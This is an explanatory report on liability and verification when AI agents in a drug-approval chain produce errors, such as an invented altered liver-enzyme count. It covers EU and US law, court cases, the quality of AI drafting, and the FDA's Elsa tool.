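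*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that the company at the end of a chain may not know about a risk. A supplier may keep the risk confidential for commercial reasons or be unaware of it too, or the risk may arise only when two companies' systems work together. The paper argues that the law should consider what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, without excusing the final user. This approach fits the altered liver count, where the contractor created the error but the drug maker had a chance to catch it.

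### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still governs older ones. The European Parliament's summary gives the date as 9 December, but a correction in May 2026 moved it by a day.

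The directive expressly counts software as a product. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists AI systems and software that customers use online among the products covered. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. Information as such is not a product, according to the directive's introductory recitals. The contractor's agent could therefore be a defective product, but the table it produced probably could not.

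A company can be a manufacturer without selling software, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. This could cover a contractor that builds its own agent. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product, outside the original manufacturer's control, also counts as the manufacturer if it then puts the product into service or makes it available on the market.

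Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used purely for work, or the loss of private data. The drug maker couldn't use it to recover lost sales from the contractor.

**Disclosure of evidence.** A claimant who has made a plausible case can require the defendant to hand over relevant evidence. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. They can require a company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which would be difficult if its systems had exchanged only latent messages.

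**Presumptions.** The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court will presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

If the claimant proves a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. If the claimant has excessive difficulty proving the defect or the causal link, as can happen with complex technology, but shows that it is likely, the court must presume it. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

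If two companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from either, and the company that pays can then seek a contribution from the other. A company still owes the full amount even if a third party also contributed to the harm, and no contract can limit the injured person's rights.

A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product was released. This defence doesn't work if the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control, so a supplier that keeps updating an agent remains responsible for what the updates do.

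Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right generally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. Partners who delete their logs after two years may therefore have no evidence to defend themselves with.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly sets duties for companies and does not set out who compensates whom. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" uses, which include hiring and decisions about public benefits. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider will get. Another company in the chain becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system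 so that it becomes high-risk.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use such a system, to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and make sure the data they feed in is suitable, as far as they control it. They also have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they suspect a serious risk, they have to stop using the system and tell the provider.

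Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Drafting a summary for a drug approval is not on the list of high-risk uses, so most of these rules probably don't apply to the invented chain. Where they do apply, a breach could help a claimant, because under the Product Liability Directive courts presume that a product is defective if it doesn't meet certain safety requirements.

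### Contracts that software makes

Agents can also place orders and accept terms, so a company may discover a contract that none of its employees knew about. In the United States, the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents courts from rejecting a contract merely because "electronic agents" formed it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the party to be bound. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every state has adopted, adds that two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what they did. Under that Act, the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake govern most errors by the software.

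The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), from the United Nations' commission on trade law, deals with AI more directly. It has no force until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree who an automated action is attributed to. If they haven't agreed, it is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Attribution identifies the person behind an output, but it doesn't settle whether that person has to pay.

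Article 8, which countries can leave out, covers deals that an agent was not meant to make. The other party can't rely on an agent's action if the company behind the agent could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the company didn't expect it.

Suppose the drug maker's purchasing agent should order 500 test kits at €40 each, or €20,000 in total, but orders 5,000 for €200,000.

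- If the drug maker has ordered about 500 kits every month for three years, the supplier should probably have noticed. The drug maker may then be able to refuse the order.
- If its orders have ranged from 300 to 6,000, the supplier had no reason for suspicion, and the order stands.
- If the drug maker's own tests had shown that the agent sometimes adds a zero, it could have expected the mistake. The order then stands even if the supplier was suspicious.

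If the supplier also uses an agent that accepts the order within seconds, nobody at the supplier will have known about the order. Article 8 still allows a court to ask what the supplier ought to have known. UNCITRAL considered adding guidance on how to establish a party's state of mind in such cases, for instance from the design of the party's system, but left this to judges.

Under the Model Law, a company that breaks the law or a binding contract also faces the same consequences whether an employee or an AI agent acted, unless another law provides otherwise. The Model Law doesn't affect any claim the company may have against its software supplier.

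### What courts have decided so far

The best-known cases each concern a company's own tool or a single supplier, so neither settles who is liable in a longer chain.

Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot suggested he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterwards, which the airline's rules did not allow. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found in his favour.

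According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently gave him misleading information, and that he lost money by relying on it. The tribunal said the airline's argument implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man* puts the damages at C$650.88.

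The tribunal handles claims of up to C$5,000, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. The tribunal did not examine whether the airline could recover the money from whoever supplied the chatbot.

*Mobley v. Workday* is an American case about whether a software supplier can be liable for what its customers do with its product. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time, once less than an hour after applying at 12:55 a.m. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability.

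In July 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed part of *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024) to continue. Federal discrimination law also covers an employer's "agents", which here means companies or people acting for the employer, not AI agents. The court held that Workday could be such an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had handed it their traditional job of rejecting applicants. His claims that Workday's tools had a discriminatory effect could therefore proceed. The court dismissed his claim that Workday discriminated on purpose and rejected his argument that it was an employment agency.

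At that stage, the court had to assume that Mobley's factual claims were true, so it did not decide whether the software discriminated. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that in May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed a group claim for age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to dissolve this group and to refuse a wider class action that could cover millions of applicants. She plans a hearing on the wider action in March 2027.

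Workday argues that each customer sets up the software differently and makes its own hiring decisions, and that nobody has shown its tools assessed most of the applications. The problem of many hands then serves as a defence, because the more the customers' systems differ, the harder it is to try the applicants' claims together.

### One altered figure and an injured patient

This scenario assumes the medicine reaches the EU market in 2027. The laboratory sends correct readings, which show ALT above three times the upper limit in 12 of 200 patients on the new medicine. The contractor's agent changes the 12 to 2 while reformatting the table. The drug maker's agent repeats the 2 in its summary and writes that liver problems were as rare as with the older medicine, which also had 2 in 200. The regulator approves the medicine without requiring a warning or regular blood tests, and a patient's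 liver fails.

| Claim | Legal basis | What the claimant has to prove | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient against drug maker | Product Liability Directive | The medicine lacked a warning that people could expect, and this caused the injury | The injury had another cause |
| Patient against drug maker | Negligence | The drug maker checked the dossier carelessly, and this caused the injury | It checked as a careful company would |
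| Patient against contractor | Negligence | The contractor owed patients a duty of care and broke it | Its duties were only to the drug maker |
| Patient against the supplier of the contractor's agent | Product Liability Directive | The agent was defective, and this caused the injury | The contractor misused it, or the link is too remote |
| Drug maker against contractor | Contract | The table broke the agreed terms and caused a loss | The drug maker approved the table, or a cap limits the claim |
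| Contractor against its software supplier | Contract | The agent did not perform as promised | The supplier excluded this use |

The details of negligence and contract law vary between countries, and so does whether the patient could sue the regulator. The laboratory should be able to stay out of the case if its signed records show that it sent the right readings.

The patient's claim against the drug maker under the directive is probably her strongest. She doesn't have to find out which agent changed the number, because a product's labelling and instructions count when a court decides whether it was defective. The drug maker can't reduce her compensation by blaming the contractor. Many countries accept the defence that science could not detect the risk at the time, but the correct count was in the laboratory's data all along. The regulator's approval doesn't protect the drug maker unless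 a legal requirement caused the defect.

The drug maker would probably contest whether the medicine caused the injury. The trial gives a rough estimate. If about 2 in 200 patients would have had raised enzymes anyway, the medicine accounts for the other 10 of the 12:

(12 − 2) ÷ 12 = 83%

This is evidence that the medicine, rather than chance, probably harmed her. But the groups were small, raised enzymes are not liver failure, and the older medicine may also affect the liver. The drug maker could also try to show that her doctor was already testing her blood, so a warning would have changed nothing.

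Her claim against the supplier of the contractor's agent is much less certain, because the agent's error harmed her only through a table, a summary, an approval and a prescription. The directive is too new for courts to have decided whether such a link is close enough for the supplier to be liable.

### Contract terms that settle disputes early

The outcome of most disputes between the companies will depend on their contracts. The terms below are examples for the drug approval, and a lawyer would need to adapt them to the country and the work.

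| Term | Possible wording | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Named responsible person | Each company names an employee who can stop its agent and answers questions within one working day | Who should have acted after a warning |
| Limits on the agent | The agent may change formats but not values, and may not order goods for more than €20,000 | Whether a change or an order was authorised |
| Meaning of fields | Version 2.1 of the definitions is part of the contract | Whether a count was wrong or followed another definition |
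| Audit rights | After a suspected error, the drug maker may examine the logs and instrument reports within five working days | What happened, and who pays for finding out |
| Notice of model changes | The contractor gives 30 days' notice and repeats the joint test | Whether a new model caused the error |
| Liability cap | The contractor pays up to €100,000 per incident, with no cap for deliberate misconduct | How the companies share the loss |

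The named person should have the time and authority to carry out a real review. Otherwise, the company has only chosen in advance whom to blame. Naming her also doesn't transfer the company's liability to her.

Limits on an agent work best if the other party knows about them. Under the Model Law, a supplier that has agreed to the €20,000 limit could hardly claim that it expected an order for €200,000. The partners can also agree to reverse obvious mistakes. UNCITRAL mentions trading platforms whose rules already provide for reversing erroneous transactions.

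Caps determine how much of a loss stays with the company that dealt with the injured person. If a court awards the patient €400,000, the drug maker pays it in full. Even if the contractor was entirely at fault, the drug maker can recover only €100,000 under the contract and bears the other €300,000. It could negotiate a higher cap, but the contractor would probably charge more, and a cap above what the contractor can pay is worth little without insurance. Under a special rule in the directive, a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree in advance not to recover compensation from that company.

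Non-binding guidance can help companies decide what to include. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, recommends that organisations limit an agent's powers before deploying it, make people meaningfully accountable for it, use technical controls throughout its life and help users act responsibly. Ignoring the framework is not in itself unlawful, but in a negligence case a court might treat such guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

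### Whether existing law is enough

Those who think existing law is sufficient can point out that it has adapted well so far. The tribunal in the Air Canada case applied the ordinary rules on misleading statements. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental development of rules that courts already applied to simpler automated tools. The court in the Workday case relied partly on a 1984 decision about employers who delegate their functions, according to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*. During the drafting of the UNCITRAL Model Law, one view was that a special rule on unexpected actions was unnecessary and could even interfere with established legal principles.

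The opposing argument is that a right to compensation is of little use to people who can't prove their case. UNCITRAL also acknowledged that an AI system's output can be hard to explain or trace to its source, which makes the existing rules harder to apply. Some people never learn that an AI system was involved. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports that few lawsuits have been filed over AI in hiring, and that experts think many applicants may not know employers use it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* adds that holding one company responsible for everything makes little legal sense when several contributed to the result.

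Existing law can usually identify a company that has to answer for an agent, and these cases give no reason to make an agent a legal person. Proving a claim is harder, and the EU directive addresses this with disclosure and presumptions. But the directive covers only certain kinds of harm, so it would do little for someone who loses a job opportunity or a benefit payment because of an error made several companies earlier in the chain. They have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination, and may have to reconstruct the chain with much less help from the court.

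## Drafting a regulatory submission with AI

The drug maker has to answer for every figure in its dossier, including those that another company's agent produced. In the invented example, the dossier has so far consisted of a few tables and one summary. A real dossier is much larger and repeats the same figure in several documents, so a language model could change it in any of them.

### From trial data to a dossier

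Hospitals record each patient's test results and adverse events in a trial database. An adverse event is any medical problem that occurs during the trial, whether or not the drug caused it. When the last patient has finished, the trial team resolves open questions and locks the database. Programmers convert the data into standard datasets and run programs that produce tables, following an analysis plan that statisticians wrote in advance. Medical writers then describe the tables in a clinical study report for each trial, and summarise the reports together.

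Regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan use a shared structure for the result, the common technical document. It has five modules:

1. regional forms and the proposed label
2. summaries
3. manufacturing and quality
4. laboratory and animal studies
5. clinical study reports

The liver count of 12 would appear first in a table in module 5, then in the study report and the summary, and possibly in the label that doctors read.

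Drug makers use language models mainly for writing. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* (Baser, 2026), a review of AI in health evidence, lists Pfizer, Merck and Novo Nordisk among the companies that report faster drafting of study reports or related documents.

### How good the drafts are

The most detailed test comes from Takeda, a drug maker, and Weave, which sells the drafting tool. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025) took two old applications for permission to start human trials and had the tool redraft the summaries of laboratory and animal studies. An experienced regulatory writer scored the drafts.

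| | First application | Second application |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents | 18,870 pages | 11,425 pages |
| Time for the AI draft | 3.7 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Estimated time by hand | about 100 hours | about 100 hours |
| Overall quality score | 70% | 78% |
| Completeness of the toxicology summary | 32% | 59% |
| Emphasis in the toxicology summary | 7% | 37% |

The tool was much better at reproducing facts than at choosing which ones mattered. Correctness was above 89% in every part, but about 35% of the summaries lacked essential details of how a study was designed, and the text was three to five times too long. The tool also made factual errors, such as confusing an onset of 7 hours with one of 11, or an increase with a decrease.

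Eser and colleagues report no critical errors, which is hard to reconcile with their own results. They had defined critical errors in advance, giving as examples a wrong "no observed adverse effect level" (the highest dose at which a study finds no harm) and the omission of the mandatory dose formulation analysis, which confirms what the animals actually received. The drafts assigned such levels to test-tube studies, where they don't apply, and left out that analysis every time.

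The time saving is also uncertain. Takeda's writers estimated the 100 hours from experience, and nobody wrote a summary by hand for comparison. The 3.7 hours cover only a first draft. If an expert then needed 40 hours to correct it, the saving would fall from 96% to 56%. The tool ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which is old by late 2026, and a newer model may omit less.

Peer-reviewed evidence on clinical reports is older still. In a 2023 competition that Pfizer organised, six technology companies used GPT-3.5 and smaller models to draft safety sections for 22 study reports. *Using large language models for safety-related table summarization in clinical study reports* (Landman, Healey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the teams differed most in factual accuracy. Some let a person intervene while the software extracted the tables, which made the extraction much more accurate. Pfizer's researchers expected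 time savings of 20% at first and up to 50% later, but did not measure them.

Related work on published studies allows a better comparison with people. Baser cites a peer-reviewed test with 12,814 items of data from 107 trials, in which a model was right 96.2% of the time, people 95.3%, and people with the model's help 97.9%. A conference abstract reported that an autonomous system saved 81% of the time but found only 48% of what it should have, compared with 89% for people working alone. A mixed team saved 51% of the time and found 81%.

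Suppliers make larger claims. In pharmaphorum's *Balancing efficiency with risks*, Brandon Rice, Weave's chief product officer and a co-author of the Takeda test, claims a 70–80% reduction in drafting time and 96% factual accuracy across 100 studies, but gives no data. Even if the accuracy figure is right, a document with 1,000 factual statements would contain about 40 errors. Baser found that companies claim savings of 40% to 97% in regulatory writing. None of these figures was based on a comparison with a concurrent control group, and all came from companies that used or sold the tool.

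Faster drafting also shortens the whole project by less than these percentages suggest. Certara, another software supplier, says a study report takes about four weeks to write and 83 days from locking the database to final approval. If AI cut the writing time by 80% and nothing else changed, the total would fall by 27%, from 83 days to about 61.

### What regulators ask of AI-written text

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a framework for judging AI that produces information or data to support a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Its guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), excludes "drafting/writing a regulatory submission", but only where this use doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. The guidance is not binding, and according to Baser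 it was still a draft in September 2026.

Under this condition, the contractor's agent in the invented chain falls within the guidance, because it counts patients and so produces data. An agent that only corrects grammar falls outside it. The drug maker's agent is harder to classify. It only writes, but it could influence a decision about safety if it adds the word "mild" to the liver finding. The FDA encourages companies that are unsure to ask early.

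For AI within its scope, the draft sets out seven steps, from defining the question the model helps to answer to deciding whether the model is adequate for it. The amount of evidence needed depends on the model's risk, which combines its influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. The contractor's agent would be high on both if nobody recounted the patients. Having a tested program recount them from the readings would reduce the agent's influence, so the drug maker would need less evidence about the model.

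In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published ten joint principles for AI in drug development, including a risk-based approach, a clear purpose for each model and good documentation. The principles are too broad for a company to work out from them how many figures to check. The EMA's 2024 reflection paper is more specific about text. The agency expects close human supervision when AI drafts product information, such as the patient leaflet, and a quality review before the company submits it.

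Companies apparently don't have to tell either agency that AI drafted a summary, since none of the instruments Baser lists for them contains such a rule. Some bodies that advise whether health systems should pay for a drug go further. Canada's Drug Agency, for example, wants transparent reporting of AI used to produce evidence. But only 3 of 1,391 documents from such assessments disclosed any use of AI. Baser thinks many companies read the rules as covering only AI that writes text, and wants them to declare what the AI did, such as selecting the evidence or defining which patients count. A reader told only that "AI assisted with drafting" would not know that an agent had chosen the liver cut-off.

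The FDA has been stricter about AI-written manufacturing records. Its warning letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) went to a Michigan manufacturer that had used AI to write drug specifications and procedures. According to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026), the company had not validated its production process before distributing its products, and said its AI agent had never told it this was required. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes the FDA's response that an authorised person in the firm's quality unit must review and clear any output from an AI agent. The letter doesn't specify how much review would be enough, a question the article raises. The case concerned internal records, but the FDA is unlikely to be more lenient with a company that blames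 its AI for an error in a dossier.

### Who certifies the dossier

In the United States, an authorised official of the company, or its agent, signs the application on Form FDA 356h. The signer certifies that the data and information in the submission "have been reviewed" and are true and accurate to the best of their knowledge. The form carries a warning that a wilfully false statement is a crime.

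An honest mistake is therefore not a crime, but the official also certifies that a review took place. If nobody has read an AI-written summary, it is hard to see how she could sign truthfully. She can't read the whole dossier herself, so she must rely on the people who checked each part, and should ask for a record of who they were and what they compared.

The EU's 2001 medicines directive puts more emphasis on who writes the submission. Experts with the necessary qualifications must draw up and sign the detailed summaries, and the application must set out those qualifications. The directive predates language models by two decades and doesn't specify whether an expert who corrects an AI draft has drawn it up. She would have a stronger claim to have done so if she had decided what the summary had to cover before the model wrote it.

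### Sending data instead of prose

Regulators already receive some of the evidence as data. For trials that began after December 2016, the FDA requires standard datasets with each patient's results, so its reviewers can recount the 12 patients themselves. Two other projects extend the use of fixed fields.

The first is version 4.0 of the electronic common technical document, in which the FDA has accepted new applications since September 2024. It gives each document an identifier and describes it with terms from a fixed list, so software can determine whether a required report is missing, which document replaces an earlier one and where the company has reused a file. But the documents themselves are still mostly PDFs, and the format won't reveal a mismatch between their contents, such as a figure of 12 in the liver table and 2 in the summary.

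The FDA's PQ/CMC project for structured manufacturing data goes further by turning some of the content into fields that hold, for example, the tests a drug has to pass, the permitted limits and the results for each batch. If the limit for an impurity is 0.20% and a batch contains 0.24%, a program can flag that batch at once, whereas in a PDF somebody has to find the number first.

The fields may leave out the explanation. In a prose section, the drug maker could write that the third batch came from an early version of the process, which it has since changed. It could also explain why 0.20% is a safe limit. Unless the format has a place for such reasons, the regulator's system receives only a failed test result. The company should therefore keep a short written justification and link it to the field it explains, so that a reviewer can also examine the reasoning and disagree with it.

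### Invented references and facts

Baser found no documented case of an invented reference in a drug application, or in a submission to a body that assesses a drug's value. This is weak reassurance, because most of a drug application is confidential and outsiders can't check its references.

The documented cases are related ones, involving texts issued by the government rather than dossiers submitted to it. A US government health report of May 2025 cited studies that don't appear to exist, and the listed first author of one confirmed that she hadn't written it. According to PolitiFact, the false references had correct formatting, named reputable journals and included realistic identifiers. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that a federal judge found non-existent citations behind a health department policy on teenage pregnancy.

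Such errors would reach the FDA more easily through citizen petitions, in which members of the public or companies ask the agency to act. Wagner writes in *FDA's AI Tool Can Now Review Your Submission in Six Minutes* that AI-generated petitions are proliferating. He is a lawyer who advises companies on the risk, and he names no petition, so his article doesn't show that any contained invented references or facts.

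A company can also copy a false reference from the scientific literature into its submission. An audit in *The Lancet* searched four databases for the titles of 97.1 million references and classified 4,046 of the references, in 2,810 papers, as fabricated (The Decoder, *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*). The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 57 in early 2026. The audit can't prove that AI invented the references, and paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) may explain some. Maxim Topaz, who led the audit, told CBS News that an AI app had put a fake reference into one of his own papers and that several rounds of peer review missed it (*AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*).

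### A procedure for drafting

The drug maker can still use a model for the first draft if it organises the checks around the errors described above.

1. **Freeze the source data.** Lock the datasets, tables and definitions before drafting, and give them a version number. A late correction creates a new version, and everything that depends on it has to go through the checks again.
2. **Tie every figure to its table.** The model marks where a number belongs and what it counts, such as patients or episodes, and software inserts the value from the table. The software rejects any figure without a source, or whose description doesn't match the table's.
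3. **Regenerate and compare.** Run the table programs again on the frozen data and confirm that the results are the same. Have the model draft the text a second time, and look at every claim that appears in only one version. Two matching drafts may still share a mistake.
4. **Have a person check claims of safety and efficacy.** She should begin with the tables and list the findings that the summary has to contain, then look for them in the draft. If she starts with the draft, she may find wrong sentences but will easily overlook missing ones. She also has to judge words such as "mild" or "comparable", which software can't look up in a table.
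5. **Verify every reference.** Software can search for the title and identifier. A person then opens the paper and confirms that it supports the sentence, because a model can also attach a real paper to a claim it doesn't make. An unpublished company report won't be in public databases, so someone has to find it in the company's files.
6. **Keep versions.** Add each draft and the people's changes to the provenance records. An article in Clinical Leader (2026) advises companies to keep a timestamped log of the data they submit, the regulator's questions and their own answers.

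The human checking is manageable. Suppose the summary contains 40 claims about safety or efficacy and cites 60 papers. At ten minutes per claim and five per paper, the checks take 11 hours and 40 minutes. Someone drafting the summary by hand would need to do many of the same checks, so only part of this work is extra.

### One adverse-event count in the procedure

Suppose the 12 patients with raised liver enzymes had 15 episodes between them, because three patients had two each. The frozen table contains both numbers. The model drafts the sentence "Liver enzymes rose in 15 of 200 patients (7.5%)" and links the 15 to the table.

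The number matches the linked entry, so a program that compared only values would accept it. But the model described it as a count of patients, and the table labels it as a count of episodes. The software rejects the sentence in the second step, and the corrected version reads "12 of 200 patients (6%)".

The procedure misses a different error. Under the analysis plan, liver results count until 30 days after a patient's last dose, but the contractor's program stops counting on the day of the last dose. Patient 0171 had an ALT of 150 U/L ten days after her last dose, above the cut-off of 120, so she should be included and the correct count is 13.

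Running the program again gives 12, because it makes the same mistake each time. The table, the study report and the summary all agree, so the medical writer finds nothing wrong when she compares them. A second programmer who wrote her own program from the plan, without seeing the first one, would probably get 13 and ask why the counts differ. This costs more than running the old program again, so the drug maker might reserve it for the few counts that could change the regulator's decision. But if the plan had said only "during treatment", both programmers might have stopped at the last dose.

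## Reading AI-written submissions with AI

In the invented drug approval, the last of the four systems belongs to the regulator. It condenses the drug maker's summary for a human reviewer, who may have little time to check the material it is based on. The FDA already gives its staff a tool that can do this, but has published much more about the tool's features than about its accuracy.

### Elsa's first year

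The FDA launched Elsa, a language model for its employees, on 2 June 2025 (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool ‘Elsa’ ahead of schedule*). According to the FDA, Elsa helps staff read, write and summarise. It can summarise adverse event reports for a safety assessment, compare drug labels and write code for databases. The models behind it do not train on data that companies submit.

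Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said a reviewer had told him that work that once took two to three days now took six minutes. BioSpace's *FDA’s AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality* quotes the remark and reports that the speed of the launch surprised experts. The quoted remark omits what the task was and how long it took to check the result. If the task used to take two eight-hour days, doing it in six minutes would be 160 times as fast, but a proper check lasting four hours would reduce the overall gain to about four times.

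From the start, some staff found Elsa accurate and useful, while others got wrong answers (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*). CNN spoke to six current and former employees in July 2025, and three of them described Elsa as helpful for work such as meeting notes (Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*). But three employees also told CNN that it had invented studies or misrepresented real ones. One of them said, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable" (Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*). These few anonymous accounts don't show how often this happened.

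Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, told Regulatory Focus that Elsa "can't hallucinate" when staff make it cite documents from a library, but could hallucinate without one. He added that several people look at anything the agency publishes. Citations make checking easier, but a reviewer still has to open the cited document to see whether it supports the claim.

### Elsa 4.0 and HALO

In December 2025 the FDA gave all employees access to AI agents for tasks that include reviewing products before approval and validating reviews. The FDA says using them is voluntary. In May 2026 it released Elsa 4.0, which can generate documents, analyse numerical data, draw charts and convert scanned pages into searchable text. Staff can also build their own agents.

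HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 of the FDA's sources of application and submission data, may be the more important change for drug makers. Employees previously had to upload documents to Elsa. The FDA has begun to connect the two systems so that staff can query the data directly. In Walsh's words, "Elsa sits on top of our data". The reviewer in the invented example could ask about liver findings without first deciding which files to open. This would save her time, but she would see less of the dossier unless she chose to read more of it.

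HALO also raises a confidentiality question. The FDA isn't allowed to use one company's application to inform its review of another's, so the reviewer can't compare the new medicine's liver results with unpublished data on a competitor's drug. Turow, in *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, warns that staff could combine such sources by accident, now that the awkward old systems no longer keep them apart. Officials replied that the agency doesn't fine-tune models on companies' data and that its use of the Model Context Protocol leaves a record of where information came from. They have also said that HALO separates data by centre (the FDA's divisions for drugs, biological products and so on), though that alone wouldn't separate the data of two drug makers whose applications go to the same centre.

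The FDA says that human experts verify all inputs, analytic processes and uses of the output. That is unlikely to mean they read everything. One of the old applications in Takeda's drafting test drew on 18,870 pages of source documents. At a minute per page, reading them would take about 315 hours, or almost eight working weeks. Presumably the experts choose what goes into the tool and judge what comes out, which is a weaker safeguard.

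### How much reviewers use it

Walsh said that the share of FDA staff who regularly used generative AI rose from about 1% in early 2025 to more than 80% by spring 2026 (The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials*). In April 2026, health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told a congressional committee that over 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools to speed up drug approvals (Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*).

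These figures don't show what people use the tools for. A reviewer counts as a user whether she asks Elsa to tidy up her meeting notes or relies on it to find every safety problem in a dossier. In July 2025 Makary said most staff used it for its "organization abilities", such as finding studies and summarising meetings, although he had earlier said it would revolutionise approvals (NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*).

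Hogan Lovells reports that officials at a food and drug law conference in May 2026 emphasised that AI was not making regulatory decisions, but did not rule it out for the future. An AI summary can still influence a decision that a person formally makes. If the summary leaves out 12 patients with raised liver enzymes, for example, the reviewer may approve the medicine without a warning.

The people responsible for these tools have also changed. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that Makary, Walsh and the acting chief information officer had all left, and that it was unclear who now governed AI across the agency. In September the FDA appointed Jared Seehafer as its first deputy commissioner for technology and AI (BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis embody the FDA’s stabilization, Seehafer signals AI revolution is coming*). By November the agency had set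 up one council for external policy and another for internal operations. It described the use of AI in reviews and inspections as "assistive" (National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026)). The FDA now calls the technology "super intelligence" because an executive order requires the term. The new name doesn't mean the tools have become more capable.

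The European Medicines Agency has its own AI initiative, Regulus, which Turow mentions but does not describe. A company that submits the same dossier in both markets should therefore expect two different systems to process it.

### What tests of AI readers show

The FDA doesn't seem to have published an accuracy test of Elsa. Turow reports that the agency has built REN Bench, an automated framework that checks models' outputs against the FDA's own datasets, but she gives no results. The only accuracy figure she gives is 98%, which is what officials report for removing confidential information from documents before the public sees them. She doesn't explain how they measured it, and a high score on redaction wouldn't show that the same tool can assess a safety summary.

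The nearest public test is *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), with three FDA researchers among its authors. It tested commercial and open models on questions about drug labels and found substantial gaps in their ability to keep to what the label says, find information in long documents, and decline to answer when they should. It did not test Elsa, which may use other models and has its own search software. Still, a label is much shorter than a dossier, so the models' trouble with long documents is a bad sign.

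*Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* tested models' judgement by having them use a standard checklist to decide whether the way a trial was run could have distorted its results. It compared their answers with those in reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that evaluates medical evidence, and with those of a second set of human reviewers.

| Question about the trial | Agreement with Cochrane | Agreement with the other reviewers |
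|---|---|---|
| Was the allocation of patients random? | 75% | 85% |
| Did missing data distort the result? | 70% | 83.8% |
| Did the authors select which results to report? | 73.8% | 93.8% |
| Overall risk, for the effect of being assigned the treatment | 57.5% | 65% |
| Overall risk, for the effect of sticking to it | 70% | 70% |

Agreement on the overall ratings is probably lower partly because one serious problem is enough to change them. But some of the disagreement also comes from the people. On selective reporting, the models matched one set of people 20 percentage points more often than the other, so if the percentages cover the same trials, the two sets of people must have disagreed on at least 20% of them. An AI reader that agrees with a human reviewer in 70% of cases may therefore be less far behind a second human than it seems.

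Neither study used a full dossier, which gives a model more chances to notice a contradiction but also far more text in which to miss one. The studies also did not test whether a summary preserves the findings that matter. Takeda's drafting test checked this for a writing tool, whose drafts reproduced facts well but often left out essential details. It would be unwise to assume that the regulator's tool does better until someone has measured it.

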